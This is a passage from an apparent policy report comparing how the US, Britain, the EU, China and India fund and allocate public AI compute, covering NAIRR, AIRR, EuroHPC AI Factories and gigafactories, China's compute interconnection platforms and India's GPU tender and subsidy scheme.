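The programme's legal and financial position is also uncertain. When the NSF invited bids in September 2025, Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR, despite bipartisan support, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. The centre's $7 million a year will pay for coordination, and new processors will have to be paid for by another funder.

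A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, considered that problem in 2026. The NSF had commissioned it to study the future of the agency's research computing. *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, a summary of the findings, reports that more researchers rely on shared computing and hardware costs are rising rapidly, but public investment hasn't kept pace. The committee recommends that the NSF form "whole-of-nation" partnerships with other agencies and with vendors, and give computing a higher place within the agency. It also wants the NSF to concentrate on what students and researchers need most and can't get from their own institutions.

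That last recommendation would favour large, modern clusters over the modest GPUs that often sit idle on the National Research Platform. Partnerships could bring in more machines than the NSF can afford, but NAIRR's paused cloud resources show that the more an agency relies on vendors' contributions, the less it can promise researchers for the following year.

### How Britain allocates Isambard-AI and Dawn

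Britain instead paid for its own supercomputers. The first stage of AIRR cost £250 million (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Isambard-AI alone has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation, which gives it about as much computing power as CSET found in the whole of the early NAIRR pilot. The government funds the machines and the two universities host them, so Britain avoids most of the negotiation with providers that NAIRR requires.

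AIRR is open to universities, companies and public bodies. Researchers can apply through calls run by UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, and start-ups can get compute through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that also invests in them.

Ministers decide the programme's size and broad purpose. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 proposed going further, with programme directors who could quickly assign large amounts of compute to projects of national importance. These directors would choose projects themselves based on a minister's priorities, so their role would fall between that of a review panel and that of a minister.

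### The November 2026 evaluation

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade commissioned the consultancy London Economics to evaluate how AIRR was set up and how it performed in its first phase. Salmon reports that the consultants judged it a clear success and called the speed of construction "remarkable" for a government project, since such projects often take many years.

Universities used AIRR most, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access. About two fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. The consultants also found that it had improved the skills of the people who run the machines and helped universities work with companies.

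A survey of users is better at finding dissatisfaction than at measuring benefits. People who have received expensive computing time have good reason to call it worthwhile, particularly if they hope to receive more. Their answers also can't show what they would have done without it, such as buying cloud time or using a smaller cluster at their own university. Researchers who never gained access had no experience of AIRR to report.

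The evaluation's timing also limits its findings. AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period the consultants studied, so its managers rarely had to refuse one good project to run another. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that Britain can build a supercomputer quickly and fill it with useful work, but it provides little evidence of how well the programme chooses between projects when computing time is scarce. London Economics found signs that capacity was already starting to constrain demand as Sovereign AI brought in start-ups.

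A companion report on Britain's wider investment in AI compute gives a central estimate of £6 in benefits for every £1 of public spending. This supports continued investment, but it is not a measured return, because many of those benefits are still in the future. The department that published the estimate also pays for the machines.

### The plan for a twentyfold expansion

In its 2025 Compute Roadmap, the government promised to expand AIRR to twenty times its size by 2030. It committed more than £1 billion to this, along with a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. Supercomputers age quickly, so part of any new spending only keeps the programme from falling behind. In the year after November 2025, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th on a widely used ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

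The department also asked another consultancy, Technopolis, to estimate future demand. Salmon reports that Technopolis expects demand to rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, an increase of about 28 to 33 times. Even a twentyfold expansion would therefore leave AIRR meeting a smaller share of demand.

The absolute figures are hard to believe if they describe Britain alone. Supplying 33–40 billion hours a year would require about 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running continuously, roughly a quarter to well over a third of all the AI compute that was probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of current British demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million a year. Either the two estimates measure different things or the total is far too high, and the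 government shouldn't base its processor purchases on that total.

The survey behind the Technopolis report is more useful for deciding whom to serve, although it probably over-represents people who already use national facilities. Almost half of users ran work on local or private clusters. In universities, national facilities accounted for just under a third of use. In a separate analysis of publications, references to AI had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years. Reviewers used to judging physics and computer science will need colleagues who can judge requests from those fields.

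### Expert reviewers and ministers

Both countries combine expert judgement with political direction, but in different proportions.

| | NAIRR | AIRR |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns or hosts the machines? | Universities, federal laboratories and companies | The universities of Bristol and Cambridge, with government funding |
| Who decides? | Reviewers, then a committee that includes the providers | UK Research and Innovation through open calls, and Sovereign AI for start-ups |
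| What do they share out, and by what rule? | GPU-hours, cloud credit and access to models, by merit, readiness and need | Time on two supercomputers, by application or government priority |
| How do they settle conflicts? | The committee cuts requests or moves them to another machine | The government can change how much goes to each route |
| Who can act against misuse? | Each provider, which controls accounts on its own machines | The host universities, which control accounts on theirs |

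Ministers can act faster than a review panel and could assign a machine in a day. NAIRR's successful applicants hear within three months and then wait up to three weeks for an account. Under the early call, applicants who submitted by the 15th of a month were due a decision before that month ended, so the process seems to have slowed as the pilot grew. But reviewers can handle hundreds of small requests each year, while a minister would have to delegate them to officials or experts.

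Political decisions are also easier to reverse. The Labour government and its predecessor argued at length over whether anyone had allocated the money for the Edinburgh supercomputer. A researcher with a 12-month award from a panel has more certainty than one waiting for a machine that ministers are still disputing.

Expert review is usually fairer to applicants without political contacts, since everyone answers the same questions and NAIRR publishes the awards. But Dahan warns that proposals often fail because the team hasn't shown experience at a similar scale, so review tends to favor teams that have already had a large cluster. Start-up allocations help with small tests but don't fully close the gap in experience.

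Sovereign AI raises a different concern about fairness, because a fund that invests in a company has a financial reason to give it compute ahead of a stronger applicant in which the fund holds no stake. Publishing the allocations and the reasons for them would let outsiders check for favouritism. Having people outside the fund approve the largest allocations would be a stronger safeguard.

Ministers have their clearest advantage over reviewers with very large projects. The first section's training run of 10^25 operations would occupy all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's GPUs for 53 days at the speed assumed there, leaving none for other users. Reviewers who score each proposal on its merits have no natural way to decide whether one model is worth disrupting hundreds of other projects. A minister can make that choice and answer for it in Parliament, while experts advise on whether the project would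 work.

Large projects may also deserve closer scrutiny for safety. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, proposed that NAIRR require more risk review for larger allocations. They argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that their uses are hard to predict. The criteria that Dahan lists don't mention the risks of the finished model. This omission matters little at 14 GPUs per team, but it would matter more if either country began to award teams thousands of GPUs.

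### Who benefits from public compute

Davies and Vipra (2025) criticise programmes of this kind in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Drawing on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries, they found that most public compute serves researchers first, which limits its power to steer AI towards wider public needs. They also warn that public compute can strengthen the companies that already dominate the market, because governments buy their chips or pay for time on their clouds, and researchers who learn on their tools may keep using them.

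The first criticism applies to both programmes, since universities are AIRR's heaviest users and NAIRR describes its users mainly as researchers, educators and students. NAIRR's early call did include non-profits and state, local and tribal agencies, and AIRR is adding start-ups. But eligibility isn't enough if a housing charity has nobody who can estimate its GPU needs or run a training job, so Davies and Vipra recommend providing skills and other support alongside the machines. The operations centre's training could help, although its stated audience is still researchers, educators and students.

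NAIRR's supporters have a better answer on market power. Dempsey argues that its varied systems keep options open for more than one vendor. Red Hat gains from that variety because it sells software that runs on many vendors' hardware. Dahan's list includes processors from Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Intel, which few university researchers could try otherwise. But Dempsey acknowledges that most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. All 1,360 of the newest GPUs on the federal list are also Nvidia's. A few experimental machines let researchers compare alternatives but do little to reduce Nvidia's share.

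Davies and Vipra propose attaching conditions to public compute, coordinating purchases with industrial policy and protecting decisions from industry lobbying. NAIRR already requires open results, which prevents a company from keeping publicly supported research to itself, but it has little power to ask more of suppliers that donate their services. Britain has more bargaining power because it pays its suppliers, and it could use its £1 billion expansion to ask for software that also runs on competitors' chips.

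## Europe's jointly funded supercomputers

Britain paid for Isambard-AI alone and can decide alone who uses it. Many other European governments buy their largest supercomputers jointly with the European Union, so they have to agree on how to divide the computing time. They do this through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body founded in 2018 and based in Luxembourg. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which national ministers have since amended to cover AI, sets its basic rules. The central rule is that each funder receives computing time in proportion to its share of a machine's funding.

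### Members, owners and hosts

EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its members are the EU, participating states and industry associations. *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a EuroHPC presentation from March, counted 37 states and three associations. By September there were 38 states, according to EuroHPC JU's *Leading the Way in European Supercomputing*. Some of these states, such as Norway and Iceland, are outside the EU.

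The European Commission, the EU's executive, and each state send one representative to the governing board. The associations can attend but not vote. The Commission casts half of all the votes as a single block, and the states share the other half in a way that depends on the decision:

- On access policy, every state has an equal vote, and at least half of them have to agree with the Commission.
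- On where to put a machine, only EU member states vote. At least 55% of them, with at least 65% of their combined population, have to agree with the Commission.
- On who supplies a machine and what happens to it afterwards, only the states that pay for it vote, in proportion to their contributions. A decision needs 75% of all votes.

A country that hosts nothing therefore has a say in who uses the EU's hours, but not in which supplier a host chooses.

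EuroHPC owns its most powerful machines outright and co-owns mid-range ones with the states that host them. A hosting entity, usually a national supercomputing centre, runs each machine under a hosting agreement. After at least five years, the board can transfer a large machine to its host, which pays for the machine's remaining value. A country that already hosts one must wait five years before it can bid for the next generation.

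EuroHPC's members are more firmly committed than those of the National Research Platform. A state can leave with six months' notice, but it must still meet its existing commitments and can't take EuroHPC-owned machines with it.

### Dividing one machine's hours

The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running a high-end machine, and the host country or a consortium of countries pays the rest. Suppose a machine has 10,000 GPUs, each available for 8,000 hours a year after maintenance, for a total of 80 million GPU-hours a year. It costs €400 million over its lifetime, of which the EU pays half and three countries pay €120 million, €60 million and €20 million. The regulation lets the countries divide their hours as they like, but they will probably divide them in proportion to what each paid.

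| | Contribution | GPU-hours a year | Votes on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €200 million | 40 million | 50% |
| Country A | €120 million | 24 million | 30% |
| Country B | €60 million | 12 million | 15% |
| Country C | €20 million | 4 million | 5% |

Country A and the Commission together have 80% of the votes, which is enough to choose a supplier without the others, but the Commission and Countries B and C have only 70%, which is not enough. A member's share of the votes can differ from its share of the hours. If the EU paid 40% of the cost, its hours would fall to 32 million but it would keep half the votes.

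The governing board decides who can use the EU's 40 million hours. It can sell up to a fifth of them, or 8 million, to commercial users at market prices. Most of the rest goes free to researchers, public bodies and small firms. The three countries hand out the other 40 million hours under their own rules, so a researcher in country A can apply to a national programme as well as to EuroHPC.

### Disputes, defaults and emergencies

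Each host must send the board an audit report and usage data every January. Under each hosting agreement, disputes go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. EuroHPC can therefore sue a host that withholds computing hours, whereas NAIRR's operations centre has to persuade its providers. However, a court case would be far too slow for a researcher who needed those hours within the month.

If a state fails to pay what it promised, it loses its votes until it pays, and the board can expel it. The Commission can also reduce the EU's contribution when other members fall short.

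The EU can request immediate access to the supercomputers in emergencies and for uses it considers essential to its security and defence, and EuroHPC's executive director must grant it. This is a political priority of the kind a minister might set, in a system that otherwise allocates access based on contributions and applications.

### How AI Factories give out time

*Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added AI Factories to EuroHPC's work. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer designed or upgraded for AI with staff who help people use it. EuroHPC owns the new machines, and the EU again pays up to half. The amendment requires dedicated access for start-ups and for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, broadly firms with fewer than 250 employees). To qualify, projects must aim to develop "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values.

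The way in depends on the size of the request. *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation for users, gives these terms:

| Route | Intended users | Size of award | Longest duration | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Companies with some experience | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 4 working days |
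| Large Scale | Companies with demanding AI projects | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and EU-funded projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after a cut-off date |

A node is one server, which often holds four GPUs.

The two smallest routes handle requests in the order they arrive. For a Playground request, staff check only whether the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access*. This light check is sensible for 5,000 GPU-hours, or about 30 GPUs for a week, because a full review could cost more than the computing time wasted on a bad award. Large Scale applicants go through expert review, but with two cut-off dates a month they can expect an answer within about four weeks, while NAIRR's applicants can wait three months.

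The start-up in the earlier example wants 168,000 GPU-hours in one week, so it would have to use Large Scale. It could probably get the hours more easily than 1,000 GPUs at once. Large Scale awards last at least three months, and 168,000 GPU-hours spread over three months is an average of about 77 GPUs.

Even the largest award, 2.4 million GPU-hours, is small by the standards of leading developers. It would cover about a third of the 10^25-operation training run described in the first section, which takes nearly 7 million GPU-hours.

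*Access calls for AI Factories*, from EuroHPC's LUMI supercomputer in Finland, explains that start-ups and SMEs get free computing time for innovation, and other companies can pay per use. EuroHPC's open science rules require most users to share what they learn, but small firms working on their own products are exempt. This removes an obstacle that a start-up would face at NAIRR. All users agree to acknowledge the resources in related publications and to submit a report when their award ends, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*.

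### Awards and use

EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* states that by October 2025 there were 19 AI Factories in 16 EU countries, and that the EU and participating states had committed more than €2.6 billion to them and their smaller partner sites. Many of these factories opened for applications before their own machines existed. *EuroHPC AI Factories* (2026), a presentation from January, lists ten that were still waiting for new systems, some of which EuroHPC had not yet bought.

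By then EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. The total covers all its supercomputers and includes conventional scientific work, so the AI Factories account for only part of it.

The total also counts hours awarded rather than hours used. A team that receives 50,000 hours and uses only 20,000 still adds 50,000 to it. Hosts must report actual use to the board every year, and EuroHPC's annual activity report must show how much time each state's users consumed. Publishing a utilisation rate for each AI Factory beside its awards would show whether the shortage is of machines or of firms ready to use them.

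### Gigafactories

AI gigafactories are meant to close the gap with the largest American clusters. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which took effect on 20 January, defines them as facilities that can handle very large models from development to large-scale inference. According to its preamble, they are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factories. Officials have mentioned more than 100,000 chips per site, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI Factory.

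The Commission estimates that each AI gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Governments don't want to pay most of that, so private consortia will build and run the sites. The EU contributes up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more states must contribute at least as much. The consortium pays the rest and all the running costs.

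Suppose the computing infrastructure costs €4 billion and includes 100,000 chips. The EU and the host country could each pay €680 million, and the consortium would pay the remaining €2.64 billion. Each party gets access in proportion to its share of the capital cost, so the EU and the host country would each receive the equivalent of 17,000 chips running all the time, and the consortium would have 66,000 to use or rent out.

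The public partners get a better deal than these percentages suggest, because the consortium also pays for the electricity and staff needed to run their 34,000 chips. In return, the consortium receives €1.36 billion towards equipment that it would otherwise have to finance itself.

Instead of buying equipment, the EU can promise to buy computing time of the same value for at least five years. EuroHPC would then own none of the machine. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, calls this use of public money "guaranteed demand". A guaranteed customer makes it easier for a consortium to borrow, but the EU would bear some of the risk that prices fall. If rental prices kept rising as they did in 2026, a fixed price would save the EU money.

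EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026 for up to seven sites. The EU hopes to raise over €10 billion in public money and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. That split is close to the 34% public share in the example. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts the EU's planned investment at €5 billion. That is more than the €4.12 billion ceiling that the January regulation sets for the EU's standard contribution to all of EuroHPC's work. The regulation permits extra money if other members match it, so the plan is legal, but the extra money still has to be found.

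In September the programme was still at the selection stage. Independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids for technical quality, benefit to Europe and financial viability, and the governing board makes the final choice. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would have 700,000 in total. In December 2025, OpenAI alone was using about two and a half times as many H100-equivalents, although each gigafactory chip would probably count as more than one H100-equivalent.

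### National return and European merit

A host country's taxpayers expect a return on their money, but the best projects may be in other countries. EuroHPC settles this by dividing computing time between the host and the EU before a machine starts operating. The host keeps its share, and applicants from every eligible country can apply for the EU's share. This avoids yearly disputes over whether, for example, a machine in Finland should run jobs from Portugal. Having national programmes within a European one also resembles the nested layers that Ostrom found in successful commons.

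The drawback is that at most half of the computing time is awarded on merit at European level. An excellent team in a country without a machine can compete only for the EU's share, while a weaker team in a host country can also apply for that country's share. The board monitors how much of the EU's time goes to each country. If a country gets very little, the board can propose training and other support, but the country has no right to a quota under the regulation.

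Computing time also doesn't transfer easily between hosts. Since January 2026 a state has been able to give EuroHPC spare time on its machines, mainly for start-ups and SMEs, but this doesn't count towards the state's own contributions. A host with idle machines therefore has little reason to take part, a problem that EuroAI's credits are meant to solve.

National return probably also explains why Europe has 19 AI Factories instead of three or four much larger ones. Having more sites puts support staff closer to local firms and gives more governments a reason to pay, but it also divides the chips among locations, which makes it hard to use them together for one training job. The gigafactory rules allow a project to cover several sites, even in different countries, but at least one site must reach full gigafactory scale by itself.

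*EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), by the EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, is the best-known outside review of EU policy in this area. It concluded that the Commission's coordination with member states had had limited effects, that investment targets were too vague, and that the monitoring of investment was not systematic. The review covered AI policy as a whole and was done before the AI Factories existed, so it is indirect evidence about EuroHPC. EuroHPC's contracts address part of the criticism, because a country has to commit money to a particular machine before EuroHPC buys it. The process is still slow. The Commission announced its plan for AI infrastructure in April 2025, and the call for gigafactories opened more than 15 months later.

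### Science and industry

The rules for EuroHPC's existing machines favour scientists over companies. The 20% limit on commercial sales protects scientists' access, and the access policy gives companies' AI innovation projects at most 30% of the EU's time. In the example, that is 12 million hours a year, enough for five projects of the maximum size. Start-ups with large projects would therefore face a shortage early, even if the machine still had room for research.

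Gigafactories, by contrast, give about two thirds of their computing time to a consortium that has to earn back its investment, and public users share the rest. The regulation tries to protect science by reserving some of the EU's portion for EU-funded research and giving that research priority in scheduling. The EU can also give free time to teams building advanced open models, and would choose those teams through a Europe-wide competition.

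This arrangement is reasonable if the sites attract enough paying customers. If they don't, the consortium may ask governments to buy more computing time or let it cut services. The public partners will then be negotiating with the only operator of a machine they have already helped pay for.

### Participants from outside the EU

EuroHPC is more open to foreign users than to foreign owners. Its FAQs list applicants from Britain, Israel, Turkey and Tunisia, among others, as eligible for the EU's share of computing time on its older machines. By contrast, the company that represents a gigafactory consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and owners established there. Foreign companies can still join a consortium if their country has a suitable agreement with the EU or if they meet security requirements.

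Once a site is running, the consortium manages it but needs advance approval for some decisions from a public body made up of the Commission and the states that funded the site. These decisions include changes of control, moving critical assets out of the EU and access deals with foreign organisations that might threaten European interests.

The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European companies, wants these powers used strictly. Its March 2026 letter to EuroHPC's governing board, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, supports the gigafactories as a way to reduce dependence on foreign technology providers. The forum's members would also face less competition if the board kept foreign companies out.

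Even if ownership rules limit a site to European owners, its chips will still be American, as Stan points out, so the site will depend on American suppliers for replacements and upgrades.

Customers may cause more trouble than owners. The developers most able to rent tens of thousands of chips for years are American, and a consortium with 66,000 chips to keep in use will want their business. The site may struggle financially if the public body turns them away, but accepting them would mean that Europe had subsidised compute for the companies it hoped to catch up with. The regulation leaves the detailed eligibility rules for foreign users to each hosting agreement, so governments will face this choice when they negotiate the first contracts.

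## Government coordination of commercial providers in China and India

EuroHPC can share out computing time because it helps pay for the machines. China and India have left most ownership to companies and local bodies, so their national governments need other ways to influence who uses the machines. China's ministries plan where data centres should go and write common standards so customers can find spare machines. India's government collects price bids from companies and pays part of the cost for users it approves.

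### Eastern demand and western electricity

At the end of 2025, China had 14.5% of the world's computing capacity, second to the United States, according to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary from the business news outlet Yicai. Three state telecoms companies hold 28% of the Chinese market, public clouds such as Alibaba's 25%, and specialist firms 22%, while platforms owned by local governments hold the rest, about a quarter.

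In 2022 China's central government launched a policy called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Most customers are in the east, which is short of electricity, while the west has plenty of wind, sun and water power. The policy designated eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. The hubs near big cities take urgent work and the remote ones take work that can wait, according to the state broadcaster's *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (央视新闻, 2026). Zhangjiakou, for example, can send data to Beijing within two milliseconds. Companies in Chongqing send data 2,000 kilometres to Xinjiang, train models there using wind and solar power, and have the results sent back.

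By June 2026 the west had 32.6% of China's AI compute and the east had 55.9%, but 郭 cites market estimates that put only 11% of demand in the west and 74% in the east. The policy intended the west to have a surplus, but this works only if eastern customers can use it. Some can't, because a signal from certain regions takes up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai and some services need an answer within five milliseconds. Training tolerates such delays but accounts for only about a quarter of China's AI compute. Some inference can also wait, such as summarising a company's archive overnight, so the western centres' potential market extends beyond training.

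### The 2025 interconnection plan

Telecoms companies, cities and research bodies have each built their own networks for sharing compute. 中国信通院's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report from a state research institute, describes these networks as separate strips by industry and blocks by region. Customers struggle to find capacity, move work to it and use it well.

In May 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan to connect compute providers, the Action Plan for Compute Interconnection (*算力互联互通行动计划*). It calls for common standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, along with national, regional and industry platforms that link the leading providers. By 2028, almost all "public compute" should be on a network where users can find and obtain it on demand. The plan doesn't define public compute, so it is unclear whether a cluster that Alibaba keeps for its own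 models would count.

The identifier is a code that records the owner, location, type and capabilities of a pool of processors. The ministry also wants three sets of rules: one for how providers connect, run jobs and leave; one for measurement, pricing, trading and privacy; and one for reliability.

### Finding and buying capacity

Under the ministry's design for the platforms, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a provider registers with the service centre of a regional node. The centre gives the provider's machines an identifier and files the details with the national node. The provider then connects through a standard interface that makes its offerings visible to the node. Companies that want to resell compute or dispatch other people's jobs register separately.

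Suppose the start-up in the earlier example is in Shanghai and asks its regional service centre for 1,000 processors for a week. The centre searches one set of records for suitable machines and another for network routes to them. It might find 600 processors nearby and 1,000 in Ningxia, in the north-west. The start-up needs all its processors in one place, so it chooses Ningxia and books a dedicated line. Transferring 100 terabytes of training data at 10 gigabits a second would take about 22 hours. The node collects information on the job while it runs and reports it to the national node.

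This makes searching easier, but the start-up still needs a provider willing to sell at a price it can afford. The design covers the search in far more detail than the sale, and it does not specify who would settle a dispute if the Ningxia provider took its machines back on the fourth day.

The design divides each regional node between companies and regulators. Companies run the service centre, the connections to providers and the search system. The local communications regulator runs the identifiers and monitors security. In Guizhou, the companies are the provincial power grid and the local branches of the three big telecoms companies, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026). Those telecoms companies also sell compute, and the design explicitly lets a node's operator act as a reseller. An operator could therefore put its own machines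 at the top of the search results. To detect this, the regulator would need to see how the node ranks offers as well as which machines it has registered.

Buyers also need a common unit to compare offers. One cloud company, 九章云极, sells compute by the "degree", which it defines as 312 trillion operations a second for one hour, at 18 yuan each. Its chairman, Fang Lei, said ordinary customers rarely use more than 20% of the GPU capacity they rent for a single business task (王 and 杨, 2026, *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺*). Charging for operations instead of hours moves the cost of idle time from the customer to the provider, which then has a reason to fill that time with other work. But the unit doesn't measure memory, network speed or software.

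### Progress by late 2026

The ministry's China Computing Power Platform had connected ten provincial platforms by August 2025 and all 31 by September 2026. 林 (2026) reports in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* that more than 200 providers had listed over 2,000 products on it and more than 10,000 businesses had registered as users. These counts of sign-ups and listings don't measure how many processor-hours anyone has bought. 林 also lists faster progress on dispatching work between regions among the next steps. At that stage, the platform could monitor capacity across the country more easily than it could direct jobs to it.

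The National Data Administration, a separate agency, runs a second platform for monitoring and dispatch, which it still describes as a trial. By August 2026 the platform covered 1.45 million petaflops of AI compute and more than 20 dispatching organisations had joined, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). The industry ministry put the national total at 2.185 million petaflops at the end of June, so the platform covered about two thirds of it. That total had grown by 177% in a year, as 央视新闻's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) reports, and the ministry had approved regional nodes in 17 provinces.

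A third network links supercomputing centres, more than 30 of which had joined by the time 环球网 reported on it. Its organisers credited it with raising the centres' average utilisation by 40% in 2024, but they didn't explain how they measured this, and demand for compute was rising anyway. The Taiyuan centre said it joined because it could sell idle time and borrow other centres' expertise, which is believable.

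China therefore has several national networks intended to end fragmentation. They could share data through the common identifiers, but a provider that must connect to two or three of these networks has extra costs, and an owner whose machines are already fully used gains little from connecting.

### Idle centres and scarce chips

Chinese data centres offered about 38 billion processor-hours of AI compute in 2025, and customers used 14 billion of them, or 36.8%. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) attributes these figures to the same state institute that described the strips and blocks. The unused 24 billion hours equal 2.7 million processors sitting idle all year. A research institute owned by the server maker Inspur estimated average utilisation at about 30%.

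观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) points out that people in the industry use "utilisation" in at least five ways: the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of machines switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of that use advances a training run, or how much capacity earns money. In one western centre with about 1,000 processors, less than half the racks were full and the installed servers were less than 30% busy, so the site was doing under 15% of the work it had room for. One provider told reporters in June 2026 that its utilisation had passed 100%, which must refer to something other than the share of capacity in use.

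Several kinds of evidence strongly suggest that machines are sitting idle. In a July 2025 story carried by Malay Mail (2025), Reuters reported that thousands of centres backed by local governments had produced a glut, and that China's state planning agency was reviewing the whole sector. Developing Telecoms, summarising the same report, adds that investors or officials had cancelled more than 100 projects in 2024 as financially unviable.

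Yet the best machines are in full use. Alibaba's chief executive has told investors that almost no processors in its cloud are idle. 郭 finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips can't meet demand, while most centres with lesser-known brands have little work. Most AI software relies on Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei has its own equivalent, CANN. Moving a model from one to the other takes engineers and time, and the model may not run properly afterwards.

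This limits what the 2025 plan can achieve. A common identifier lets a customer find 1,000 idle chips of an unfamiliar make in Gansu, but the chips will stay idle if adapting the customer's software costs more than the cheap hours save. The plan calls for shared software libraries and for training runs that combine different makes of chip, but 郭 reports that linking unlike chips still causes a large loss of efficiency. Running a whole job on one make of chip is much easier, so the platforms will probably do more good by matching each job to a single cluster than by merging clusters.

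### Why cities keep building

According to 赛格大道, higher authorities judge local officials by investment, the number of racks and total computing power, while companies track hours sold and the cost of each answer their models produce. An official can therefore meet every target with a centre that nobody uses. In 2024 there were 458 tenders related to AI computing centres, and one county in Shandong, Dong'e, at one point planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

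The national network may add to this competition. *全国一张网，新一轮城市算力“卡位战”打响* (杨, 2026) describes cities vying for a place in it. The 17 provinces with regional nodes include six that had no hub under the 2022 policy, and officials elsewhere have reason to want the same status. Small centres can still succeed, though. 杨 reports that one in Lichuan, a county-level city in Hubei, runs at more than 80% of capacity by serving local tourism, government and aerospace users. It seems to have been planned around specific customers.

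Common standards could also hurt providers. Li Jingyi, an executive at the cloud company 光环云, told a conference in September 2026 that sellers of near-identical compute can compete only on price (温, 2026, *告别卷规模、卷价格？*). A platform that lists every provider's machines in the same format makes them look more alike. Customers would benefit from lower prices, but a provider with loyal customers might prefer not to list its machines.

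### What Chinese authorities can require

The ministry can't use the 2025 plan to force such a provider to join. The plan describes itself as market-led, relies on verbs such as "encourage", "promote" and "support", and sets no penalty for a company that doesn't share its machines. A spokesman for the state planning agency likewise said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, according to *布局万亿新赛道 共织算力“一张网”* (于 and 刘, 2026).

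Authorities have firmer powers over information and energy. In January 2025, Shanghai's economy and information commission gave operators a week to register every centre with more than 100 standard racks (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). Its inspectors also check large computing facilities against compulsory energy-use limits (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知*, 2026), but neither power lets the commission choose a centre's customers.

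Providers that volunteer take on further duties. When Shanghai invited suppliers to join its platforms in 2026, it asked them to promise to connect their machines, report their capacity and give local users stable service, normally for at least a year (上海市数据局, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026). The central government can act more directly through the three telecoms companies it controls, which planned to spend nearly 90 billion yuan on computing networks in 2026. It can tell them to build nodes and connect to them, but it has to rely more on regulation, persuasion and the prospect of customers when dealing with Alibaba or a private data-centre firm.

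### India's tender and subsidy

India started with far fewer processors than China, and its first step was funding. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) lists $600 million in subsidies for GPUs intended for users including start-ups, other private companies and universities. The subsidies are part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with an initial goal of at least 10,000 GPUs.

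India's government buys access to machines that suppliers continue to own. Companies that pass a technical assessment bid an hourly price for each type of processor. The lowest bid sets the rate for that type, and other qualified companies can join if they match it. In January 2025 the government announced that ten bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs in the first round, at an average of about 116 rupees (a little over $1.30) an hour. Matching gives the government several suppliers at the lowest price, but a company with higher costs may have to drop out or offer only machines it can't sell elsewhere.

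Users apply through an online portal, which opened in March 2025. They describe their project and the compute they need, and IndiaAI reviews the request before approving a subsidy of up to 40%. At the average rate, the start-up's 168,000 GPU-hours would cost about 19.5 million rupees. With the maximum subsidy, the start-up would pay 11.7 million and the government 7.8 million.

The discount gives start-ups a reason to resell compute. A start-up that pays 70 rupees for an hour worth 116 could sell it for 100 and make 30 rupees without training anything. Davies and Vipra list government oversight and the prevention of resale among India's conditions of access. A ban is hard to enforce because a start-up can resell compute by running somebody else's job on its own account. The supplier's usage records would show when the processors were busy but not always who the work was for. Reviewers can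 reduce the risk by approving only as many hours as the project plausibly needs and asking for results at the end.

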